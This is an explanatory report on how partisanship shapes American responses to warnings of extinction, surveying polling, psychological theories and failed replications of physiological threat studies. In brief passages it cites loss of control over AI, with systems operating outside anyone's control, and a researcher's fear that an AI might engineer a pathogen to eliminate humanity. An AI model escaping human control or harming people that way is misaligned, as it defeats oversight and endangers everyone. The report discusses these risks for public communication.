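# Explaining Existential Risk to a Politically Divided Public

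## Existential risk, party identity and two stereotypes about news audiences

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity's prospects never recover. Scientists and campaigners have warned of nuclear annihilation since the 1940s, and later warnings have covered engineered diseases, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The American public splits by party on many subjects, and the people who issue these warnings often assume they know how each side will respond. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on Americans.

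### Existential and catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death, that need not end humanity. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction or a permanent collapse.

Congress defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk in federal law in December 2022. Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is narrower than the usual definition because it omits permanent collapse. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Congress also asked for an assessment of six dangers. AEI, a right-leaning think tank in Washington, lists them as AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear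 war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Research on public opinion about existential risk focuses mostly on four threats. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years, and famine would then kill people far from any explosion, though climate modellers disagree about how much smoke would rise. An engineered pandemic could start with a virus altered in a laboratory so that carriers spread it for weeks before they fell ill. Extreme climate change means warming well beyond what most projections cover, with harvests failing on several continents at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control over AI as AI systems "coming to operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is and how bad it would be.

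Any of the four could cause a catastrophe short of extinction, and few researchers think that a nuclear war or a hotter climate would kill everyone by itself. This makes surveys harder to interpret, because a respondent who says that nuclear war frightens her may be picturing ruined cities and never have thought about the end of the species. The word "existential" can also confuse people, since hardly anyone outside the field uses it in this sense. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from an American non-profit, recommends "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead.

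### Party identity, ideology and three news channels

Two parties, the Republicans on the right and the Democrats on the left, win nearly every American election. Most of their supporters are not dues-paying members. Political scientists use "party identity" to mean a person's sense of belonging to a party, which can last even after the person stops agreeing with the party's policies. Pollsters usually ask people whether they think of themselves as Republicans, Democrats or independents, then ask the independents which party they lean toward. Many pollsters count these "leaners" as partisans.

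Ideology, a person's place on a scale from liberal to conservative, is measured separately from party identity. In the United States "liberal" means left of centre, whereas in much of Europe it suggests free markets. Party and ideology overlap only partly. Using a survey from November 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) sorted the public into groups by political outlook. The two groups on the right that are both highly ideological and overwhelmingly Republican make up 21% of adults, far fewer than the party needs to win, and both parties depend on people who do not fully support either agenda. Studies of "Republicans" and studies of "conservatives" therefore cover somewhat different people, and a result for one group may not hold for the other.

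Framing means choosing which considerations to stress in describing an issue. A speaker can present an engineered pandemic as a danger to the old and the sick, or as a weapon that a hostile state might build. Both descriptions can be accurate. Much of the advice on reaching conservatives in effect claims that they will respond to the second and not the first.

Three cable news channels often stand in for the two sides in these discussions. Pew Research Center surveyed 9,482 adults in March 2025 for *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 57% regularly got news from Fox News, compared with 18% of Democrats and their leaners. CNN was a regular source for 48% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, and MSNBC for 33% of Democrats and far fewer Republicans. MSNBC became MS NOW on 15 November 2025 (NewscastStudio, *What happened to MSNBC?*,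 2025), so older studies use the old name. Fox News had the largest television audience, MSNBC the second largest and CNN usually the third, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). More than four in ten Republicans in the Pew survey did not regularly get news from Fox News, so "Fox viewer" is only a loose match for "conservative".

### The stereotype about worry, and its opposite

Political psychologists have long reported that people on the right are, on average, more sensitive to threats than people on the left. Live Science's *Conservatives aren't more fearful than liberals, study finds* describes this as the received view before presenting research that complicates it. A cruder version of this view has appeared in the popular press. Salon (2014), a left-leaning online magazine, described the conservative response to Central American children arriving at the southern border as "hysteria"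 and a "moral panic", citing a congressman's letter suggesting the children might carry Ebola.

Scholars have extended the idea from conservatives to Fox News viewers. Hoewe, Peacock and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Fox News Use and Americans’ Policy Preferences*, analysed two surveys, of 200 and 4,271 people. Those who used Fox News preferred stricter policies on immigrants and refugees, even after the researchers allowed for ideology, while use of CNN or MSNBC had no such link. Their hypothesis drew on earlier studies that had found stronger responses to fear and threat among conservatives. Because Fox News consumers tend to be conservative, the researchers reasoned that they are likely to respond to threat as well. That conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference about an audience from studies of conservatives in general.

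The stereotype, stated as a testable claim, is that conservatives will worry more than liberals who hear the same warning, whatever the danger. An advocate who believed this would expect conservatives to be easier to alarm about extinction, and might wonder whether it was fair to try.

Many people believe the reverse, that liberals worry about everything and conservatives dismiss threats. Climate change is the usual example. Hoewe and colleagues also cite earlier research that found both Fox News coverage and Fox News viewers dismissive of climate change. In the headline on *Apocalypse Now?*, a Fox News column by Kurtz (2025), the media are likewise "suddenly freaking out about AI", which attributes the panic to others. Kurtz sounds more worried in the column itself. He opens with a *New York Times* essay by Stephen Witt on the dangers of AI and calls its warning "pretty frightening". Witt's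 interviewees included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who feared that an AI might engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity.

Conservatives cannot be both generally fearful and generally complacent. Someone who holds both stereotypes can explain any reaction from a Republican audience, calling it fearful by nature if it is alarmed and complacent by nature if it is not. One way to resolve the contradiction is to specify the kind of threat. Live Science reports an international study in which conservatives and liberals both responded to threats, but more strongly to different kinds. This account may well be closer to the truth, but it gives up the claim about general temperament, and we can't use it to predict reactions to AI until someone establishes which kind of threat people consider AI to be.

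### The stereotype about paranoia, and its two predictions

The other stereotype is that the conservative audience sees plots everywhere. Researchers distinguish conspiracy belief, which is belief in a particular claim that powerful people secretly caused or hid something, from conspiratorial thinking, which is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. The stereotype concerns conspiratorial thinking, so a list of theories popular on the right would not establish it. The evidence would also have to cover theories that appeal to the left, and show that conservatives are readier to believe in plots in general.

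Even then, it is unclear how the paranoid listener would respond to a warning of extinction. He might embrace the doom argument for bad reasons, because he already thinks that a hidden elite means to thin out the population, and a story about billionaires building a machine that could kill everyone fits that belief. Or he might take the warning itself for the plot, perhaps as a pretext for federal control of computing. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay that the technology company AE Studio published in late 2024, raises a milder version of this second possibility, that the right might dismiss all concern about AI safety as "woke AI" posturing, "woke" being a hostile label for left-wing cultural politics.

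The two versions predict opposite responses, and the response seems to depend on whom the listener distrusts. Distrust of AI companies makes a warning about their products easier to believe, while distrust of the regulators, universities or newspapers delivering the warning makes it harder to believe.

Belief in false threats and suspicion of AI companies can both be mistaken for evidence of the stereotype about paranoia. Association for Psychological Science's *Political Affiliation Can Predict How People Will React to False Information* describes research led by UCLA anthropologist Daniel Fessler, in which more socially conservative people were more likely to find false information about threats credible. A person can believe a false report of a danger without thinking that anyone is plotting, so this result better fits the stereotype about worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September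 2026) observed that almost every version of the AI companies' pitch "sounds suspicious" to Americans, without naming a party. When people are told that future AI could be vastly more powerful, they ask why the companies are racing to build it. A study that counted this reasonable question as paranoia would find paranoia in both parties.

| Version | What a study would have to find |
|---|---|
| Conservatives are fearful | Conservatives worry more than liberals about most dangers, including those that liberals talk about more |
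| Liberals fret and conservatives shrug | Liberals worry more about most dangers, including crime, war and terrorism |
| Paranoid conservatives embrace doom | Conservatives score higher on conspiratorial thinking, and high scorers accept warnings of extinction more readily |
| Paranoid conservatives reject doom as a plot | Conservatives score higher on conspiratorial thinking, and high scorers reject such warnings more often |

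### Four things a study may measure

"Taking a risk seriously" can mean at least four things: judging the danger likely, feeling worried about it, ranking it high among the problems facing the country (which researchers call salience), or wanting the government to act.

A pollster might ask a retired electrician in Ohio, a lifelong Republican who watches Fox News most evenings, about a pandemic from an engineered virus that could wipe out humanity. He might put the chance at one in fifty over his grandchildren's lifetimes and tick "unlikely", but say he worries about it a good deal because of them. Asked for the country's most important problems, he might name prices and the border without thinking of viruses, then say that the government should ban the most dangerous laboratory experiments.

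A researcher who had only his first or third answer would classify him as a conservative who shrugs. With only the second, the researcher would classify him as a fearful conservative, and with only the fourth, as a supporter of regulation. The fourth answer also depends heavily on what the pollster proposes. If the question had been about a new federal agency with powers to inspect any laboratory, he might well have opposed it because he distrusts federal agencies, though he would have been just as worried. Ideology affects answers about government action directly, through views of what government is for, so opposition to a policy is weak evidence that someone dismisses the danger.

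Laboratory studies often measure a different trait, threat sensitivity, which is how strongly a person reacts to danger in general. A researcher could not tell what the electrician thinks about viruses from whether he flinches at a sudden noise.

### Why people who work on AI risk ask the question

Party division has long been a problem for people who work on climate change or nuclear weapons. It became pressing for those who work on AI risk around the presidential election of November 2024. *Making a conservative case for alignment* opens with the prospect of broad Republican control of government during what its writers expected to be a critical period for AI. AE Studio had by then spent months pitching its concerns to Republican lawmakers. "Alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. According to the essay, over 98% of the alignment researchers and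 effective altruists in the company's surveys that year identified as something other than conservative. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a grave danger.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. Only four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists were conservatives, while about 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. People who never read those forums had little chance of appearing, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the sample included staff of OpenAI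 and Anthropic, and 18% of the alignment researchers said they led or helped to lead an organisation in the field.

Many people in this community are neither conservative nor left-wing. LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results* list 56 libertarians, 45 liberals, 27 social democrats, 11 socialists and 3 conservatives. A libertarian may share a Republican's dislike of regulation but have little feeling for religion, nation or tradition, and so may be no better than someone on the left at guessing how a warning sounds to a person who cares about all three.

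People in the field have few conservative colleagues to ask, so they have to rely on impressions, and some evidence shows how far these can mislead. Scherer's *An Ideological House of Mirrors* reports a study in which Republicans and Democrats completed measures of "motivated social cognition", a term from the theory that needs such as certainty and security draw some people towards conservatism. They then guessed how the average member of each party would answer. The stereotype was partly accurate, since Republicans did score higher, but participants overestimated the gap. Democrats overestimated it more than Republicans did, and strong partisans of either party more than moderates.

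## Theories of how political identity affects the reception of a warning

Psychologists and political scientists have proposed at least six explanations of how a listener's politics affects their response to a warning. The explanations differ on which side should be more receptive. In two of them, the answer depends on what party leaders or the listener's own circle believe.

Suppose a speaker on the radio says, "Advanced AI could kill everyone, so governments must halt it." One listener is a conservative who owns a roofing company and thinks federal regulators mostly get in the way. Another is a liberal nurse who thinks technology companies have done as they pleased for twenty years. The speaker has presented a danger and a remedy together. Either listener could believe the danger is real but reject the remedy, or, less logically, deny the danger because they dislike the remedy.

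### Motivated social cognition

Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003), in *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, argued that people adopt conservative beliefs partly because those beliefs meet psychological needs. People who feel that the world is dangerous or unpredictable, either by temperament or because of a recent shock such as a terrorist attack, want relief from that feeling. Conservatism, which they define by respect for tradition and acceptance of hierarchy, provides relief because the familiar feels safe and powerful leaders promise protection.

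A meta-analysis of 88 samples from 12 countries found a correlation of .50 between anxiety about death and conservatism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is large for psychology, but the link was no longer reliable when *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) analysed 134 samples covering almost 370,000 people. Conservatives still perceived more threat around them, but the correlations, between .12 and .31, account for only about 1% to 10% of the variation in people's ideology.

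The theory explains why frightened people might become conservative, but it can support either answer to whether a particular warning will frighten conservatives. The roofer dislikes upheaval, and a machine that could kill everyone is about as large an upheaval as he could imagine, so he might welcome a halt. But Jost's theory also draws on system justification. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a motive, conscious or not, to defend existing social, economic and political arrangements. The speaker has just told the roofer that companies operating legally under those arrangements may be about to end the human race. He could keep his faith in the arrangements by deciding that the whole idea is far-fetched. The nurse, who has less faith in them, would have less reason to do so.

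A warning of extinction also reminds people that they will die. Jost, Stern and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Burke, Kosloff and Landau of 31 experiments on such reminders. Thoughts of death moved people to the right (a correlation of .22) and strengthened the views they already held (.35), and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. If the main effect is to strengthen existing views, the warning will leave the roofer angrier at regulators and the nurse angrier at technology companies, and neither will have thought much about AI.

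Fear of one danger need not change a person's overall politics. Leonie Huddy and Stanley Feldman, whom Jost, Stern and colleagues cite among the sceptics, concluded that the threat of terrorism after 11 September 2001 raised Americans' support for strong national security policy but did not change their broad ideology. By analogy, the nurse could come to fear AI and support a halt while remaining as liberal as before.

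### Negativity bias

Hibbing, Smith and Alford (2014), in *Differences in negativity bias underlie variations in political ideology*, link political views to physical and psychological reactions to unpleasant things. Nearly everyone reacts more strongly to bad things than to good ones, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias, but its strength varies from person to person. People with a strong bias sweat or blink more at unpleasant things, give them more attention and take more trouble to prevent them. In private life they might avoid a rough neighbourhood after dark, and in politics they favour harsh sentences, a strong defence and methods that have worked before. The three political scientists argue that the bias makes conservative views more likely but does not determine them.

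They concede that nearly all their evidence is correlational, so a person's politics might shape the body's reactions rather than the other way round. To support their view that the reactions come first, they cite a study in which mothers reported whether their four-year-olds feared the dark or became upset at sad films. The more fearful children tended to hold more conservative views twenty years later.

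Both theories trace conservatism to sensitivity to threat, so researchers have sometimes cited the same findings in support of each. Nash and Leota (2021), in *Political Orientation as Psychological Defense or Basic Disposition?*, point out that the theories make opposite predictions for ordinary circumstances. If conservatism is a defence, conservatives should react less than liberals to something unpleasant, because the defence dulls their response. If it grows out of a jumpy disposition, they should react more. Nash and Leota suggest that the defence holds until something undermines the beliefs behind it, such as confidence in the economy. Their two brain-recording experiments give some support to this idea, though in the first, with 60 students, the crucial interaction was not statistically significant.

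On Hibbing's theory, the roofer should pay closer attention to the speaker than the nurse does, because the theory covers reactions to unexpected and uncertain things, such as a future AI, as well as to open threats. The theory is much less useful for predicting what he will think of the halt. In a published reply, Malka and Soto (2014) objected that negativity bias reliably predicts social conservatism but not economic conservatism, and that its role in broad ideological conflict depends on how political elites package the two. Dislike of regulators is part of economic conservatism, so the roofer's temperament might make him worry about AI and still leave him opposed to government action.

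Another objection concerns the trait itself. Lilienfeld and Latzman (2014) argue that conservatives differ from liberals only in fearfulness, not in how they respond to bad things generally. *Are Conservatives More Sensitive to Threat Than Liberals?* (Crawford, 2017) summarizes their case that a general tendency to anxiety and low mood is mostly unrelated to ideology, while a trait combining caution and fear is associated with conservatism and appears when the danger is reasonably clear-cut. This would matter for AI because a man with a knife is a clear-cut danger, whereas an argument that future software may escape human control seems more likely to produce a vague unease, to which the nurse should be as prone as the roofer. The speaker might restore the roofer's extra sensitivity by describing something concrete, such as a virus that an AI had designed.

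Crawford similarly argues that conservatives, especially social conservatives, react more strongly to physical threats, but that liberals and conservatives react alike to "meaning threats", which upset a person's sense of identity, purpose or certainty. A warning about AI can present either kind of threat, depending on whether the speaker emphasizes deaths or humans losing their place in the world. Brandt, Wetherell and Reyna (2014) go further and argue that liberals and conservatives are likely to respond similarly to threats.

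All these accounts leave out whom the listener fears. In *Afraid of whom?*, Anspach (2022) combined a survey of 1,699 American adults with physiological measurements and concluded that the political effect of sensitivity to threat depends on the source of the threat. People sensitive to threats from other people tended to be socially conservative, while people who feared authority generally took more libertarian positions on deportation, government surveillance and the death penalty. The roofer may be as easily frightened as Hibbing's theory supposes and still turn the radio off, because the remedy depends on the institution he fears most.

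### Identity-protective reasoning

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, look to the listener's social position rather than his nerves. Their account applies when a belief about a matter of fact becomes a sign of group membership, as belief in man-made climate change has in the United States. The roofer's opinion on such a matter has no effect on the danger, whether it comes from climate change or AI. But if he disagrees with his friends, customers and church on something they regard as a test of loyalty, he could lose their trust and some of his business. So he has good reason, though he usually doesn't notice it, to read the evidence in a way that supports his group's conclusion. When everyone does this, the country cannot agree on which dangers it faces.

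*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* distinguishes accepting welcome evidence too easily, even when it is weak, from picking apart unwelcome evidence, even when it is strong. The roofer might pick apart a report on AI risk but too easily accept a column mocking it.

Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become badges of political identity. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. The theory therefore predicts no gap between the roofer and the nurse until people start to treat belief in AI extinction as a sign of which side someone is on. The gap could then run in either direction, because the roofer would resist a fear that marked out university liberals and the nurse would resist one that marked out religious conservatives.

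Kahan's best-known claim, made with colleagues, is that people who are good with numbers agree less than others do on divisive subjects, because they are better at finding support for what their group believes. To test this, the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table to interpret. Suppose 200 patients who used a new skin cream improved and 70 got worse, while 100 who did not use it improved and 20 got worse. Only 74% of the users improved, against 83% of the others, though the cream looks effective at a glance. Numerate people solved problems of this kind more often. When the researchers presented the same figures as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate.

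People may also doubt evidence because it conflicts with their prior beliefs, rather than out of loyalty to a group. Someone who already believes, for whatever reason, that gun bans reduce crime will check a table that seems to show the opposite more carefully, much as a chemist would recheck a reading that contradicted a hundred earlier ones. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments cannot separate these two explanations. When an experimenter reverses a study's result, it becomes less welcome to the participant's side, but it may also become less plausible given what the participant already knew.

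Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, more than twice the original sample, and added four topics to gun control. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and allowing for their prior beliefs reduced this effect only slightly, to 8.1 points. Numeracy helped participants equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. Kahan's claim about numerate people therefore looks wrong, at least for Americans reading tables, but the bias towards one's own side is real. Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, cites a meta-analysis in which liberals and conservatives were equally biased against information that contradicted their views.

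Some of the bias seems to come from the difficulty of the task. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only a little, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People apparently fall back on what they already believe when checking is hard work. No percentage can settle whether AI will kill everyone, so if views on the subject ever become a marker of political identity, the resulting bias will probably be harder to correct than bias in reading a table.

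### Party cues

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. Most people have no time to study AI, so they adopt the views of politicians they trust. The result can look like identity-protective reasoning, but the mechanism is simpler. The roofer can follow a cue without worrying about losing friends and without misreading the evidence, which he may never look at.

People can also learn what to fear from cues. Anspach notes that some citizens learn to see government itself as the threat from their upbringing and from political elites' messages, which warn of "big-government socialist agendas" and the loss of religious liberty. A listener may therefore have learned his reaction to the word "governments" from his party years earlier.

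This theory holds that people's response to the warning depends more on who gives it than on what it says. The roofer should be more open to it than the nurse if a Republican president gives it, and less open if a Democratic president does. Party identity should make little difference if leaders of both parties give the same warning, or if none of them mention AI. Public opinion should change after the leaders do, so researchers can test the theory by checking which changed first.

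The theory does not explain why leaders take the positions they do, and someone who checks the leaders' views only after seeing the polls can fit it to almost any result. Tappin and colleagues object that an experimenter who adds a party's endorsement to a message changes more than the listener's sense of loyalty. The roofer might reasonably trust the judgement of a senator he has voted for three times, which would make the senator's endorsement evidence, though not very strong evidence. If he treats endorsements this way, an advocate could recruit a general or a pastor he respects, who might persuade him as well as a senator could, but if he is simply being loyal, the endorsement would have to come from his party.

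### Solution aversion

In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed that people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy. A listener hears of a danger together with a remedy that offends his values. If the danger were real, he would have to consider accepting the remedy, and he avoids this by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. In the radio example, he starts to doubt the danger at the word "so", which introduces the remedy.

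This theory predicts that the roofer will doubt that AI could kill everyone, because a halt would give regulators more power, and that the nurse will find it easier to believe, because a halt would restrain companies she distrusts. Changing the remedy should reverse the pattern. If the speaker had said, "Advanced AI could kill everyone, so Washington must clear away the rules that stop American companies from building safe AI first," the roofer should find the danger more credible and the nurse less.

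Rekker describes an experiment on climate change in which some participants learned that a new technology had made regulations on carbon dioxide unnecessary. Right-wing participants were then more likely to believe the evidence that humans cause global warming, and left-wing participants were less likely to. Rekker takes this result as support for identity-protective reasoning, since a climate problem that needs no regulation is less embarrassing for the right. But the result fits solution aversion equally well. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would need to test a remedy that the listener dislikes but the listener's party supports.

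Another, less psychological explanation is that the roofer distrusts the people warning him. He may have noticed that the people who warned him about the climate and about guns asked for more regulation each time, and he may suspect that they wanted regulation first and then went looking for dangers to justify it. That suspicion may be unfair to people who work on AI, but it is a judgement about whether the people warning him are honest, and he could reach it without wishful thinking. It would also call for a different response from the speaker, who could earn some trust by supporting a remedy that the speaker's own side dislikes.

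Solution aversion is at most a tendency. The electrician in the earlier example rejected a new federal agency but still worried about engineered viruses, and the roofer could do the same with AI.

### Moral foundations

Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham trace political disagreement to five sources of moral intuition: avoiding harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In their account, liberals rely mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five. Listeners sense immediately whether something is wrong and look for reasons afterwards. A message that appeals only to harm and fairness therefore leaves out much of what a conservative cares about. Moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values the audience already holds, relies on this theory.

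The speaker on the radio appealed only to harm by warning that everyone would die. Both listeners care about harm, but liberals on average give it more weight than conservatives do, so the nurse, who is liberal, should respond somewhat more strongly. The roofer might listen more closely if the speaker said that a few companies were betraying their country, or that they were making something to replace human beings, whom God created. The speaker could also appeal to the nurse's sense of fairness by pointing out that the companies are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

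Haidt and Graham developed their argument partly against Jost's theory, which they complained treats conservative principles as symptoms of anxiety. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues, including Jost, reply that the two accounts are compatible because moral intuitions themselves have psychological causes. In their study of 225 students at New York University, those who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity tended to have more anxiety about death (a correlation of .28), and those who cared more about harm and fairness tended to have more empathy (.38). Conservatism itself had almost no relationship with anxiety about death in this sample (.06), which fits poorly with Jost's original theory. Students at one university are also a poor guide to the wider public.

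The more damaging criticism is that people may adopt the moral views of their political side instead of choosing a side that matches their morals. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues cite research by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, who used surveys that questioned the same people more than once and found that ideology predicted later moral intuitions much better than moral intuitions predicted later ideology. Talk of loyalty and purity could still win over the roofer, but perhaps because it sounds like his own side, which would make moral reframing a kind of party cue. The same words might then fail if he knew that the speaker was a liberal.

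### Predictions for the two listeners

In the table, being "open" means being willing to believe that AI could kill everyone, after hearing the speaker's original sentence.

| Theory | Which side should be more open | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated social cognition | Unclear: conservatives if they see AI as upheaval, liberals if the warning sounds like an attack on the existing order | Blaming an outside enemy instead of American institutions would favour conservatives |
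| Negativity bias | Conservatives | A vague danger, or a listener who fears government more than AI |
| Identity-protective reasoning | Neither, so long as the belief is not a badge of one side | One side adopting fear of AI, or disbelief in it, as a mark of loyalty |
| Party cues | The side whose leaders give the warning | Leaders changing their position, or both parties agreeing |
| Solution aversion | Liberals | A remedy that conservatives like and liberals dislike |
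| Moral foundations | Liberals, by a small margin | Appeals to loyalty, authority or purity |

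## Laboratory studies and world surveys on whether conservatives worry more

### An experiment in Nebraska

*Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits* (Oxley, Smith and colleagues, 2008), a study of 46 people in Lincoln, Nebraska, did much to popularize the idea that conservatives' bodies react more strongly to danger. In May 2007, the researchers telephoned a random sample of the city's residents and invited those with strong political opinions of any kind to a laboratory. The team included Hibbing, Smith and Alford, who later set out the theory of negativity bias.

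Participants first gave their views on many political questions. The researchers chose 18 positions that they thought would appeal to people anxious to protect their group, such as support for the death penalty, the Iraq War and school prayer, and opposition to immigration, gun control and foreign aid. They declined to call this scale "conservative" because it left out economics, but later accounts have mostly used that label.

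About two months later, the participants returned and the researchers attached sensors to measure their skin conductance, which rises with arousal because frightened people sweat slightly and damp skin conducts electricity better. Each participant looked at 33 images. Three were meant to be threatening: a very large spider on a frightened person's face, a dazed person with blood on his face, and an open wound with maggots in it. The researchers compared reactions to these with reactions to images of a bunny, a bowl of fruit and a happy child. They also played seven bursts of loud noise through headphones at unpredictable moments and measured how hard people blinked.

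People who scored above the middle of the political scale sweated more when shown the three nasty images, while those below it hardly reacted. The difference only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance (P = .05), meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The link looked stronger after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and education, with a standardised coefficient of .377. Harmless pictures produced no difference. The result for blinking was significant only after the same adjustments, and a finding from 46 people that depends on such choices is fragile.

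### The attempts to repeat it

Bert Bakker and Gijs Schumacher in Amsterdam, and Kevin Arceneaux and Claire Gothreau in Philadelphia, admired the Nebraska study and began using its methods. In a blog post about their project, they recall adding threatening pictures, such as a view down the barrel of a gun, to experiments on other topics. They soon noticed that people's reactions to these pictures were not systematically related to their politics.

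They then wrote to the Nebraska team, obtained the original images and followed the original procedure as closely as they could with 202 people in Philadelphia in the spring of 2018. They preregistered this study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that they could not search the results for something that worked. Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) report this replication in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, alongside two looser ones, with 352 people in the United States and 81 in the Netherlands. They found no link between conservatism and the body's response to threat in any of the three. Bakker told PsyPost, for *Replication studies fail to find evidence that conservatives have stronger physiological responses* (2020), that they had also checked under other assumptions whether a link "might be lurking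 somewhere in our data" and had found no sign of one.

They also found that a person who sweated at one threatening picture did not reliably sweat at the next. This undermines the theory as well as the Nebraska result, because the theory is that people differ in a general bodily sensitivity to threat, and that this sensitivity pushes them towards one party or another.

Other laboratories have had similar trouble. Knoll and colleagues, whose work Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025) review in *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, found that people who favoured protective policies reacted slightly less to threatening images than people who did not. In Osmundsen and colleagues' American sample, people with stronger skin reactions were more socially conservative, but they were not more economically conservative and did not describe themselves as more conservative. In Denmark there was no link at all.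 According to the data record for their study, *The Psychophysiology of Political Ideology* (2020), the problem is the instrument, because skin conductance, even when measured reliably, mostly picks up shifts of attention, which are unrelated to ideology.

Some evidence points the other way. Dodd and colleagues found that people on the right had stronger skin reactions to unpleasant images, and people on the left to pleasant ones. Arceneaux's own earlier study of state legislators and their staff found that those who reacted more strongly to threatening images moved more of a state budget towards public safety and counterterrorism. Dong and colleagues count 11 of the 19 studies they reviewed as supporting a link between conservatism and sensitivity to threat. This count gives the study of 46 people in Nebraska the same weight as a survey of tens of thousands. It also mixes very different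 kinds of work. One of the 19 studies compares levels of parasitic disease across American states rather than asking people what frightens them.

### Why 46 people were too few

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a link that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a correlation, the smallest link that a study of n people can detect with that much power is approximately

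r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin a study needs to pass that threshold four times in five. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns the quotient back into a correlation and changes small values very little. For 46 people, √43 is about 6.56, and 2.80 divided by 6.56 is 0.43, which gives a correlation of 0.40. For 202 people, √199 is about 14.1, which gives a correlation of 0.20.

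| Study | People | Smallest correlation it could detect at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Oxley and colleagues, Nebraska | 46 | 0.40 |
| Bakker and colleagues, Netherlands | 81 | 0.31 |
| Bakker and colleagues, Philadelphia replication | 202 | 0.20 |
| Bakker and colleagues, looser American replication | 352 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.40 between how much people sweat and their opinions about foreign aid would be remarkably large. Jost and his colleagues found smaller correlations, from 0.12 to 0.31, between perceived threat and conservatism, and those came mostly from questionnaires, where links tend to be stronger. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study of 46 people would detect it only about one time in four.

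Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 46 people, a correlation must be about 0.29 or more to be significant. So if the true correlation is 0.20, any significant result in the right direction from a study of that size overstates it by about 45% or more. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, so readers see the exaggerated findings but not the studies that found nothing significant.

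The calculation is rough. The Nebraska team invited only people with strong opinions, and excluding moderates tends to make correlations larger and easier to detect but less representative of the public. The replications also can't rule out a very small link. They could all have missed a correlation of 0.10, but that would account for only 1% of the variation in people's politics, which is too little to be useful in planning a speech.

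### Asking people how they feel

Sweat may be the wrong measure, since people can report whether they are worried. When Osmundsen and colleagues asked their participants how they felt about the images, the more conservative ones did report stronger reactions in both countries. According to the British Psychological Society's account of the study, the link was significant only on the two measures that reflect social conservatism.

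One possible explanation is that conservatives consciously feel more threatened even though their skin shows no sign of it. Another is that they think it right to take danger seriously and so describe themselves as doing so, much as a person who values hard work might overstate his hours. Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher (2026), in *Being of one mind*, set out to study conscious and bodily reactions together. They suspected that a strong bodily reaction might affect someone's politics only if the person noticed it.

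Researchers showed pictures of snakes, guns and other unpleasant things to people in an American and a Dutch laboratory, recorded their skin conductance, and asked after each picture how aroused they felt. The Dutch sample had 172 usable participants. The American sample had only 71, because a software update erased the timing marks for more than half of the 153 participants and the pandemic prevented further recruitment. Skin conductance again had no significant link with social conservatism in either country. Reported arousal was weakly linked to social conservatism, but the link was significant only among the Americans. People who both sweated and said they felt aroused were not consistently the most conservative.

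The three researchers' earlier results suggested that conservatives, at least in America, say they feel more threatened. They tested this again online in December 2023, with 1,094 Americans and 1,249 Dutch people, after a journal had accepted their plan. Participants rated images of a snake, a spider, a gun and an attack, along with four pleasant images. The link between reported arousal and social conservatism was practically zero in both countries, and a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, strongly favoured no link.

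These samples could have detected a correlation of less than 0.1, so I can see little reason to prefer the laboratory result over them.

The researchers concluded that negativity bias probably does not separate left from right. They quote John Hibbing, one of the Nebraska team, who wrote in 2023 that the failed replications raise doubts about the generalisation that people on the right are more fearful. In an interview for Dolan's *Yet another study disputes link between conservatism and negativity bias* (2024), Bakker said there was "not much reason" to expect a systematic link between ideology and sensitivity to threat.

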